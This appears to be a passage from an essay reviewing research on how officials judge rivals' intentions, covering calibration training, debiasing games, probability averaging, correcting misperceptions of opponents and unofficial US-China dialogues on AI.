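Some evidence suggests that some people already doubt their judgments too much. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts were underconfident in their strategic forecasts, giving probabilities too close to 50 percent. The graduates in the graffiti experiment were also underconfident. Their readings of the evidence implied probabilities that were on average 33 points away from 50 percent, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away. Teaching such people to be more doubtful would make them less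 accurate.

ACH may also replace a bias towards supporting evidence with a bias towards contradicting evidence. When the researchers changed the credibility of some evidence, 98 percent of the Dutch analysts who balanced supporting and contradicting evidence changed their conclusion accordingly. Only a third of those who relied on contradicting evidence did so, though that group had just nine or so analysts.

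The effect on judgments about AI rivals depends on people's initial beliefs, as it did in the workshop that lowered officials' estimates of cheating. Requiring analysts to list three innocent explanations for every Chinese data centre would help only if they had been too suspicious.

### Correcting and averaging the numbers

In the fifty-analyst trial, Mandel and colleagues got much larger gains by mathematically adjusting the analysts' answers afterward. First they made each person's four probabilities add up to 100 percent while changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gave 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which total 120, the researchers would subtract 5 points from each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, or by 35 percent. It helped the ACH group most, because their totals were furthest from 100. Dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better.

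Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then brought the error down to 9 points, 61 percent below where it started. Averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of the benefit.

These gains are partly an artefact of the problem. Averaging pulls the four answers towards 25 percent each, which was already a better answer than most analysts gave. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts must have had some real knowledge. Karvetski and colleagues also found large gains from correcting and averaging when they compared ACH with the Bayesian method.

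An agency could easily try this on AI. Suppose an analyst gives a 60 percent chance that China's data centres are mainly for commerce, 30 percent that they are mainly insurance and 60 percent that they are mainly for a military lead. Her estimates add up to 150 percent, so dividing each by 1.5 gives 40, 20 and 40 percent. Her manager could then average these numbers with those of two colleagues who worked separately. The correction makes her estimates consistent, but 40 percent may still be the wrong figure for a military lead. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all three analysts share, and neither does repeating a role-play.

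The same limit applies if an agency has a language model fill in the matrix many times, although a model could suggest hypotheses and rate hundreds of items in minutes. No published trial appears to have measured whether using SATs with language models makes judgments about a foreign government more accurate. Researchers could start by repeating the tribe problem with new numbers and comparing analysts who have a model's help with analysts who work alone.

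Agencies can also combine forecasts through a prediction market, in which people trade on what they think will happen. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that analysts' forecasts in a classified American market were substantially more accurate than forecasts on the same questions in ordinary intelligence reports. But the reports rarely gave numbers, so other analysts had to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. Mandel objected that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions. The readers' own forecasts, made after they read the reports, were marginally more accurate than the market's.

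Finally, an agency can correct for underconfidence by moving every forecast away from 50 percent. A common formula replaces a probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent, and one of 30 percent becomes 16 percent. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting the analysts' forecasts in this direction would remove much of their underconfidence. The same adjustment would do harm to the national security officials in Friedman's surveys, who were overconfident. Before using it, an agency would need a record of its own people's past forecasts and how they turned out.

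## Calibration training and lessons about bias

An agency can also teach its analysts to correct their own confidence. In calibration training, people state probabilities, find out how often they were right at each level of confidence, and try again. Other courses cover common biases, usually with examples and practice problems. Researchers have tested both kinds of training on larger samples than they have used for structured techniques, and some participants were officials.

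### How sure officials are

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023. They were students at four military colleges in North America and Europe, the kind that officers who reach the rank of colonel must normally attend. About a quarter were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes more than 90 percent took part, which limits self-selection.

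Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, which gave Friedman 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that the officials called 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they called 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often. But their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 that anyone would get by answering 50 percent to every question. Ninety-six percent of them would have done better if they had been less certain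 of every answer.

The Brier score punishes confident mistakes heavily. If 57 percent of a set of statements are true, someone who answers 90 percent to each one has an expected score of

0.57 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.43 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.354

while someone who answers 60 percent has

0.57 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.43 × (0.6 − 0)² ≈ 0.246

The best possible constant answer, 57 percent, scores 0.245, so moving from 90 to 60 percent captures nearly all of the available improvement. Answering 60 percent is still hardly better than answering 50 percent, which shows that the officials' strong hunches were of little use.

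Friedman compared the officials with online workers who took the same survey as one of the American classes, and with volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran forecasting tournaments. The figures are the percentages of statements that were true.

| Stated probability | Officials | Online workers | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 | 55 | 75 |
| 95 percent | 62 | 55 | 85 |

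The comparison with the online workers is fairer because the project's volunteers could choose their questions, look things up and revise their answers, whereas Friedman told the officials not to look anything up. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), he says he has also found similar overconfidence among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

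The officials might have done badly because they were not used to giving numbers. To test this, Friedman had some of them choose instead from the phrases American intelligence agencies use. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time.

Friedman found the same overconfidence in virtually any subset of his more than 250 survey questions, so a few questions with surprising answers cannot explain it. Still, the respondents answered quickly, and he presents their answers as a measure of intuition rather than of finished analysis. China sends no officials to these colleges, so nobody knows whether its officials are equally overconfident.

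The officials were also too ready to believe the statements Friedman showed them. He asked some how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110 percent instead of 100, and the total was above 100 for 244 pairs. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may like to agree.

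On average, then, each wording added about 5 percentage points. An official asked for the chance that China is racing to build superintelligence may give a higher figure than her answer would imply if she were asked for the chance that it is not. An agency could offset this by giving each version of the question to half of its analysts.

### Two minutes of reading

Before some of the surveys, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a briefing that took about two minutes to read. They learned that officials in earlier classes had been overconfident, saw a graph of the results, and were told that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Their scores then averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not seen the briefing. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put the average reader of the briefing ahead of about 60 percent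 of the control group.

The briefing was cheaper than most interventions, and it improved real officials' scores. But Friedman estimates that 91 percent of the improvement came from greater caution. The briefed officials' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 for the control group. There is little sign that they had become better at telling true statements from false ones. Their score of 0.274 was still worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

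Friedman could survey each official only once, right after the briefing, so he could not tell whether the effect would last even a week. The briefing also described errors on the same sort of question that the officials were about to answer, so what they learned may not improve their judgment on other kinds of questions.

### An hour of training for volunteer forecasters

The Good Judgment Project found improvements that lasted for months. It was one of five university teams that competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that each year the project compared volunteers who had received less than an hour of online training with volunteers who had received none. It assigned newcomers to the two groups at random. Both groups then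 spent about nine months forecasting events that intelligence agencies cared about, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

The training covered several habits of good forecasting, including averaging different estimates, updating when news arrives and watching for common biases. The most useful seems to have been starting from a comparison class. A forecaster who wants to know whether Beijing will restrict mineral exports within 90 days of a new American chip rule would first count how often it did so after earlier rules. If it did so after three out of ten, she would start at 30 percent and then adjust for what is different this time.

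Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10 or 11 percent better than the control group's in the first year, depending on which of two courses they took, and 12, 6 and 7 percent better in the next three years. These gains equal roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. The project used an older form of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the raw scores cannot be compared directly with Friedman's. On this scale, always answering 50 percent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In the second year the trained group averaged 0.34 and the control group 0.39, so both did better than they would have by always answering 50 percent, unlike Friedman's officials.

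The trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament. Chang and colleagues report that training improved discrimination as well as calibration, which makes it more valuable than a reminder to be cautious. Some of the benefit may have come from extra work. In the first year, trained forecasters made an average of 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 in the control group, and people who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate. An official who puts a probability in a memo and never revises it would not get that part of the benefit.

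The favorable results from the four years are not independent replications, because many volunteers returned and stayed in the same group. Among newcomers alone, the trained group did better in each of the last three years, by 3 to 10 percent, but none of those differences quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The analysis also covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, which could make the training look more effective than it was if it led less committed forecasters to give up.

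In its last two years, the project added lessons on politics. One told forecasters to "know the power players and their preferences", and another told them to consider other perspectives. These lessons were the closest the project came to teaching people to read a rival's intentions. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than others. Thinking about the power players made no detectable difference to accuracy, and forecasts that drew on other perspectives were less accurate.

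Forecasters chose when to use each lesson and may have turned to other perspectives mainly on the hardest questions. So the result is weak evidence that the lesson did harm, but it gives no reason to think that the political lessons helped.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a smaller trial with even less training, in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Using the app's harder version for less than half an hour modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores.

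### A course for intelligence analysts

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course has six video modules and takes three or four hours, including practice tests with feedback. One of the Canadian intelligence organisations had already used it and wanted to know whether it worked.

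Analysts on the course learn to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. Suppose one of them is 90 percent sure that a Chinese laboratory is at least six months behind its American competitors. She imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if she is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 90 percent sure and should lower her figure until she has no preference. She then imagines that her answer turned out to be wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts her figure again.

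Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts before and after the course on two tasks about the populations of large cities. In one, the analysts judged whether statements such as "New York had a larger population than Tokyo in 2020" were true and gave their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. In the other, they gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population.

The analysts' ranges were far too narrow at first, and the course greatly reduced this overconfidence, by 1.17 standard deviations. They were underconfident on the true-or-false task from the start, and the course made them more so, by 0.37 standard deviations. Across the two tests, they got about 78 percent of the true-or-false items right but gave an average confidence of only about 66 percent.

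Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general, but no better at knowing when they were right. They point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only the ranges, and harmful if they had tested only the true-or-false items. Friedman cites this trial as evidence that training improves accuracy, but accuracy improved only on the ranges.

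The trial had no control group. It also cannot show how long the effect lasts, because most of the analysts took the second test within days of finishing the course. The second set of true-or-false items may have been slightly harder, since accuracy fell from 80 to 76 percent. That would not explain why underconfidence grew, because confidence must have fallen by more than the four points that accuracy did.

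### Analysts who are not sure enough

Analysts writing real reports may err in the opposite direction from Friedman's officials. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished very well between events that would happen and those that would not, and their forecasts were well calibrated. Their errors came mostly from underconfidence.

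Psychologists usually find that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on the hard ones. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, about the research attributes this to pressure on analysts who will have to answer for a mistake, which makes them hedge most when the question is difficult and important.

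In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier research on experts. Comparing it with Friedman's work calls for the same caution. Analysts writing a report on the Middle East can spend days on a subject they know, and colleagues review their work. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions about the whole world from memory. Friedman suggests that office procedures may check people's natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it. If so, the same official might be overconfident in conversation but underconfident in a signed report.

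Suppose when the analysts in one unit say 70 percent, they are right 90 percent of the time. Their expected Brier score on those forecasts is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. If a course on overconfidence persuades them to say 60 percent instead, the score worsens to 0.18. Their reports also become less useful, since a minister who reads "60 percent" may decide that nobody knows.

American estimates of nuclear proliferation may be a closer parallel to the AI rivalry, because they depend partly on what foreign governments want. Nicholas Miller, whose study Friedman cites, examined 199 proliferation judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but became more accurate over the years. A unit that follows Chinese AI may not show either the Canadian pattern or the one in Friedman's surveys.

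Few agencies could say which pattern their analysts follow. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. Friedman says American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such records for fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism. He gave individual feedback to each participant in the classes he surveyed, and every class told him that this kind of feedback was new to them. Running the survey, processing the answers and giving the feedback took him about twenty minutes per class, so an agency could easily find out how its people err before it buys a course.

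### Games and videos about bias

IARPA also paid for training in specific biases, through a programme called Sirius. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with people recruited in Pittsburgh, most of whom had some college education. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. In the first game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to elicit bias. After each level, they learn how biased their choices were and how to do better, then try practice problems.

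Participants took a bias test before the training, immediately after it, and again online 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. In the first experiment, the game reduced overall bias scores by 46 percent immediately and 35 percent at the follow-up, while the video reduced them by 19 percent and 20 percent. In the second, the game reduced them by 32 percent immediately and 24 percent at the follow-up, while the video reduced them by 26 percent and 19 percent.

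Three of the six biases matter especially for judging a rival: confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error (also called correspondence bias), which means reading too much character into what people do, and projection, which is much the same as mirror imaging. The table gives the reduction in each, in standard deviations.

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
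|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

These are large effects for an hour's work, and they would matter if they carried over to judgments about foreign governments. But everyone in the experiments received some training, so Morewedge and colleagues could not tell how much people had improved just from having taken a similar test before. About a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session missed the follow-up. Several of the researchers had helped make the games, although an independent team checked the data.

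The comparison between games and videos is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people at random. Straight after training, people who had watched a video were better at recognising and naming the biases than people who had played a game, but they committed them more. An official who can define the fundamental attribution error after a lecture may still make it. The games probably worked better because they gave people practice and personal feedback, but they also took twice as long. The tests in both experiments measured how often people gave biased answers, not how accurately they judged anyone's real reasons.

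### An unannounced test

Critics of such training often argue that people avoid a bias only when something reminds them of it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this on 290 graduate business students in France. The students played the first Sirius game as an optional extra. They also worked through a business case in a regular class, some before the game and some up to 52 days after it, and nobody told them the two were connected.

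The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each student runs a motor-racing team and has to decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the prize money favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, and it looks inconclusive. A second graph shows the temperatures of the races without failures. Students have to compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

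Seventy-two percent of the untrained students chose to race, compared with 59 percent of the trained ones. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described this as a 29 percent reduction. The journal's current abstract gives 19 percent, which matches the raw figures (13.4 / 72.2 is about 0.19). The training still appears to have helped, but most of the trained students made the wrong choice.

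The students picked their own training dates, so those who played the game early may have been more careful to begin with. These early players did score higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and the effect remained. They also looked at only the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case, since these students were more likely to be alike. In that group the gap was wider, with 73 percent of the untrained students and 48 percent of the trained students choosing to race.

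How long the effect lasted is less clear. Of the students who had played the game at least 43 days earlier, 63 percent chose to race, compared with 57 percent of those who had played within the previous 11 days. The difference could be due to chance, but the earlier group had only 57 students, so the benefit could also have been fading.

Another difficulty is that withdrawing from the race was both the right choice and the safe one, so a course that made people timid would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that the trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that this did not account for the effect. But confidence in a decision differs from willingness to take a risk, and a second case in which the bold choice was correct would have been a better check. The researchers did not preregister the study, and in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* (2024)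 they acknowledged that it was a single field experiment and needed replication.

### From checkable questions to a rival's motives

None of these trials asked participants what a foreign government wanted and then checked their answers. The Sirius tests of attribution and projection came closest in subject, but they were about ordinary people in invented situations. The Good Judgment Project scored forecasts of what real governments would do, not what they wanted. Some of Friedman's questions concerned China, such as whether more than thirty countries had joined its Belt and Road investment programme, but that is a fact anyone can look up.

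Friedman treats the extent of Chinese leaders' ambitions as a factual matter that officials must judge under uncertainty. In principle he is right, because Xi Jinping either has or has not ordered a sprint to superintelligence. An official who is 90 percent sure of either answer should probably remember how often colleagues' 90 percent judgments turned out to be false. But the 57 percent figure is an average over many other subjects, and nobody knows the right correction for this one.

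Evidence on whether calibration carries over from one subject to another is mostly discouraging. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident on general knowledge. Kelly and Mandel found that the Canadian analysts' progress with ranges did not predict their progress with true-or-false items, though both were about city populations. However, players of the first Sirius game also became less prone to forms of confirmation bias that the game had not covered.

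Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, an analyst who judges motives may never find out whether she was right, so she cannot practise on the questions that matter most. The nearest substitute would be to practise forecasting events that depend heavily on motives and resolve within months. Researchers could randomly assign half the analysts in a China unit to an hour of the Good Judgment Project's training, then ask all of them whether Beijing will retaliate against the next chip rule and whether it will accept a proposed inspection. They would need many such questions, including some on which the confident answer was correct, to tell better judgment from mere caution.

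Teaching officials to be less confident in their estimates can also change policy in ways the teachers may not expect. In the earlier example of two officials deciding whether to hold back a dangerous training run, the American should hold back only if she thinks the chance that China will do so is above two-thirds. If a briefing on overconfidence lowers her estimate from 90 percent to 60 percent, she will go ahead. A more suspicious colleague whose estimate rises from 10 percent to 40 percent will go ahead with or without the briefing. With those payoffs, the briefing can only push officials towards racing. If they thought a race so dangerous that a one-third chance of Chinese restraint justified holding back, the briefing would change only the suspicious colleague's decision, and she would hold back.

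## Learning the rival's views from the rival: corrections, dialogue and contact

Calibration training teaches officials how far to trust what they already believe about a rival, but it gives them no new information about the rival. Perspective-getting does, because they learn the rival's views from the rival by asking, listening or reading. In Eyal and colleagues' experiment with couples, people predicted a partner's opinions better after asking the partner about them and worse after imagining the partner's day.

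Imagining a rival's view draws only on what someone already believes about the rival. In the earlier example, an American official pictured Chinese leaders rating the importance of reaching superintelligence first at 3 out of 10. If their real answer was 7, imagining their view made her guess worse. Suppose a reliable source corrects her picture to 7, but she still gives equal weight to her own rating of 9 and guesses 8. If the exercise then cuts the weight on her own rating to a quarter, she guesses 7.5, so with an accurate picture, imagining their view brings her closer to their real answer.

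A decision-maker may learn a rival's views from a correction, in which a researcher reports what the other side says it believes. She may also learn them from a conversation, or from months or years of contact. Researchers have tested corrections mostly on rival political parties within one country, whose opinions can be surveyed.

### Correcting beliefs about the other party

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, asked Americans how members of the other party would react to an action that put that party at a disadvantage, such as the participants' own party making one of its governors disclose tax returns. Other participants read that the opposing party was doing this to their own party and reported their reactions. People consistently expected more hostility than their opponents reported, but not when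 the action would help the other party.

In a later experiment, 1,122 people made the same kind of guess, and some of them then saw the true average. Everyone rated, from 1 to 100, how far the other party was being obstructive on purpose. People who had seen the true average gave ratings about 4 points (0.16 standard deviations) lower than the control group. The correction lowered ratings more among people whose guesses had been further off. Lees and Cikara found no effect a week later, though about a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then.

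The correction gave people a more accurate idea of their opponents' reactions. Nobody measured how obstructive the other party actually was, so it is unclear whether people also became more accurate when they rated its motives as less obstructive.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a political division that mattered in each country. The exaggeration and the benefit of correcting it both appeared broadly across countries. Few findings about misjudged opponents have been replicated so widely, but the opponents were all domestic.

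Beliefs about violence can be even further from the truth. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other side's support for political violence, or its willingness to take part, by 245 to 442 percent. If the real level were 10 on a 100-point scale, they would have guessed between about 35 and 54. Participants who saw the real figures beside their own guesses became less supportive of violence themselves. The preprint reports reductions of 37 percent in support and 44 percent in willingness to take part. Willingness was still lower a month later. The correction did not reduce people's dislike of the other party.

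The largest test came from the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a contest that drew 252 proposals for reducing hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tested 25 of them in an online experiment with 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, corrected participants' beliefs about their opponents. Participants guessed how far their opponents supported such practices, then saw survey results showing that few did. Their own support averaged 5.8 points lower than the control group's 26.5 on a 100-point scale.

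Another correction backfired. Participants learned that the average opponent would not accept disasters, such as large numbers of Covid deaths, to win an election. This increased their own support for undemocratic practices.

A video of British people bonding despite their political disagreements reduced dislike the most, by 10.5 points. But treatments that reduced dislike did not reliably reduce support for undemocratic practices (the two effects had a correlation of 0.25) or for violence (−0.02). Academics and practitioners had predicted correlations of about 0.5. An exchange between American and Chinese officials could likewise make participants friendlier without changing their views on policy.

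Two weeks later, an average of 32 percent of the effect on dislike remained, and 7 percent of the effect on support for undemocratic practices.

Some researchers doubt that corrections do even this much. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024) pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found the evidence weak. In its new experiments with 2,846 people, changing beliefs about the other party had no consistent effect on dislike, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices. These results rule out large, dependable benefits but not the megastudy's effect of a few points, which experiments of this size could easily miss.

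*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about 77 treatments of all kinds from 25 studies. The treatments reduced dislike by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. Combining or repeating treatments brought little improvement. Sean Westwood, the senior author, blames people's surroundings. He argues in Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) that individual efforts face "a powerful, unending tide" while politicians and media companies profit from outrage.

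*Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) reports an experiment in which corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. An American official who reads in a survey that Chinese AI researchers fear losing control of their systems will probably soon hear that the survey is propaganda.

### Legislators, and players from rival countries

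In a correction trial, *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 534 US state legislators. The legislators scored about 11 out of 100 on support for undemocratic practices, compared with 26 for the public, but they guessed that the other party's voters would score 48.

Legislators who learned the true figure scored 7.8 themselves, compared with 11.3 for those who guessed but were not corrected. Their dislike of the other party fell from 64 to 60, a change just short of statistical significance, and their support for violence did not change significantly. Only 7.8 percent of the legislators contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually willing to learn.

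The trial shows that people in office can be badly wrong about voters, a group they have every reason to understand. Anyone can survey voters, but an American senator who needs to know what Chinese leaders think cannot rely on surveys, because those leaders do not answer them.

Corrections have worked in a more violent dispute. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research in which Jews and Arabs each underestimated how much the other group opposed violence. Jewish and Arab citizens who learned the other group's actual views became more opposed to violence themselves.

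*War or Peace?* (2017) comes closest to the American and Chinese case. In its game, two strangers who know only each other's nationality have 30 seconds in which either can press a red button. In the version for American students, both received $14 if nobody pressed it. Whoever pressed first received $12 and left the other with nothing. If q is the chance that the other player will press, and a player can be sure of pressing first, then

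value of waiting = 14 × (1 − q)

value of pressing = 12

She should press if q is above one in seven, so a little fear is enough to make a peaceful player strike.

The researchers showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews in which experts described economic ties between the United States and China more positively or more negatively. The positive interviews reduced strikes against Chinese players, and the negative ones increased them. Most strikes were defensive. Information can therefore change, within minutes, how Americans treat Chinese strangers. But this information came from American television, and the experiment did not establish which interviews were more accurate.

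### Conversation and contact

In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested conversation outside the laboratory by having 230 canvassers talk with 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. Arguments alone did not change attitudes towards immigrants. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged stories with voters, hostility fell by 0.08 standard deviations and stayed lower for at least four months. This effect was half the size of Lees and Cikara's but lasted far longer.

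Kalla and Broockman then tested which part of the conversation mattered. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* they found the best support for perspective-getting, here meaning hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group, and less support for asking voters to recall a similar experience of their own. This fits Eyal and colleagues' result, though Kalla and Broockman measured attitudes rather than accuracy. Their voters were also hearing about people with little power over them, whereas an American official is listening to someone who might be planning to overtake her country.

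The subject of a conversation matters too. Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. Pairs who described their perfect day liked the other party more afterwards, but the effect had faded three months later. Pairs who discussed their disagreements, as diplomats who talk about AI have to, did not warm to each other in the same way.

Longer contact may improve accuracy. Guvensoy (2025) studied Black and White people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. All these groups tended to overestimate how badly the other group thought of them, and people with more positive contact were more accurate. But people who already judge the other group fairly may seek more contact with it. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* tested contact directly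 and found a short-term benefit.

*An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox*, a practitioners' guide by Novak, Ramsey and colleagues (2025), proposes combining the methods by correcting each group's beliefs before the two groups meet.

### Workshops for people near power

From the 1970s, the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman brought small groups of influential Israelis and Palestinians, including politicians, journalists, academics and former officers, together for problem-solving workshops. They met in private for a few days, with facilitators and no duty to agree. Each side described its needs and fears until the other could show that it had understood them. Once both sides had done this, they looked for solutions that would meet both sets of needs.

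Kelman argued that the workshops helped prepare the 1993 Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization by producing ideas, a better political atmosphere and people ready to negotiate. Several participants later took part in official talks. But Kelman ran the workshops himself, and he had invited people who were likely to become important anyway. His evidence is mostly careers and recollections, and it includes no test of whether participants understood the other side better than colleagues who did not attend.

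The accord itself would not settle that question either. Two governments can sign an agreement because each expects concessions that the other never intended to make.

Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, compared young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day workshop for Sinhalese and Tamils a year earlier with others who had not, a comparison few such studies make. Those who had attended expressed more empathy for the other group and gave more money to help its poor children. Some of the comparison group had been nominated but missed the workshop because of budget cuts, which makes the two groups more alike. The study measured warmth and generosity, and its participants were students.

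### Scientists' talks during the Cold War

The Pugwash conferences, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957, brought together American, Soviet and other scientists, some with access to their governments, to discuss nuclear weapons. The clearest case in which the conferences may have changed beliefs concerns missile defence.

American scientists argued in the 1960s that missile defences would encourage the other side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Many Soviet officials found this absurd. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the argument to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

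Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, gives the scientists much of the credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), because they spent years making the argument to Soviet colleagues who could repeat it in Moscow. But Soviet leaders also had reason to fear losing a contest in missile defence after the US Senate approved an American system in 1969, so they could have signed the treaty without accepting the theory. The scientists kept no before-and-after record of each side's beliefs, so historians have to infer them from memoirs and archives.

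### Unofficial talks on AI

Americans and Chinese have copied this model. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a private dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. It listed red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

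These meetings have produced statements, contacts and proposals. As of 2026, no published evaluation appears to have tested whether participants left with more accurate beliefs about the other country. A shared statement is poor evidence that they did, since scientists who attend a meeting on AI safety were probably already worried about AI. The scientists also cannot commit their governments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks may have helped bring about that agreement, but both governments had their own reasons to want it.

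Organisers could test in half an hour how accurately delegates judge the other side's views. Before the meeting and again at the end, each delegate would privately answer twenty questions, such as how likely it is that an AI system will escape its developers' control by 2035, and guess the other delegation's average answers. To learn whether conversation adds anything beyond a written summary of the other side's views, the organisers could give some invited experts only the summary. The results would show how well delegates understood each other, but not how well they understood the Politburo or the White House.

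### When the rival has reasons to lie

All the corrections above depend on trustworthy information about what the other side thinks. Lees and Cikara acknowledge that their participants may have played down their own reactions, which would make their opponents' guesses look worse than they were. A government planning a secret sprint to superintelligence has a much stronger reason to mislead than those participants did. An American official who relaxed her suspicions after reading that government's denials would become less accurate.

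Even opinion polls can mislead. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) measured support for the Chinese Communist Party both with direct questions and with a list method that hides each person's answer. Respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and researchers estimate support by comparing responses to lists with and without the sensitive statement. Support was above 90 percent with direct questions but about 50 to 70 percent with the list method.

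Dialogue between rival countries' scientists does not guarantee accurate judgments. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet doctors visited the United States in 1988 and blamed contaminated meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found their account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

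A messenger can also be sincere but wrong. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy that Moscow was not putting offensive missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin later said his government had not told him about them. A Chinese scientist who denies that a secret AI programme exists may likewise be honest but uninformed.

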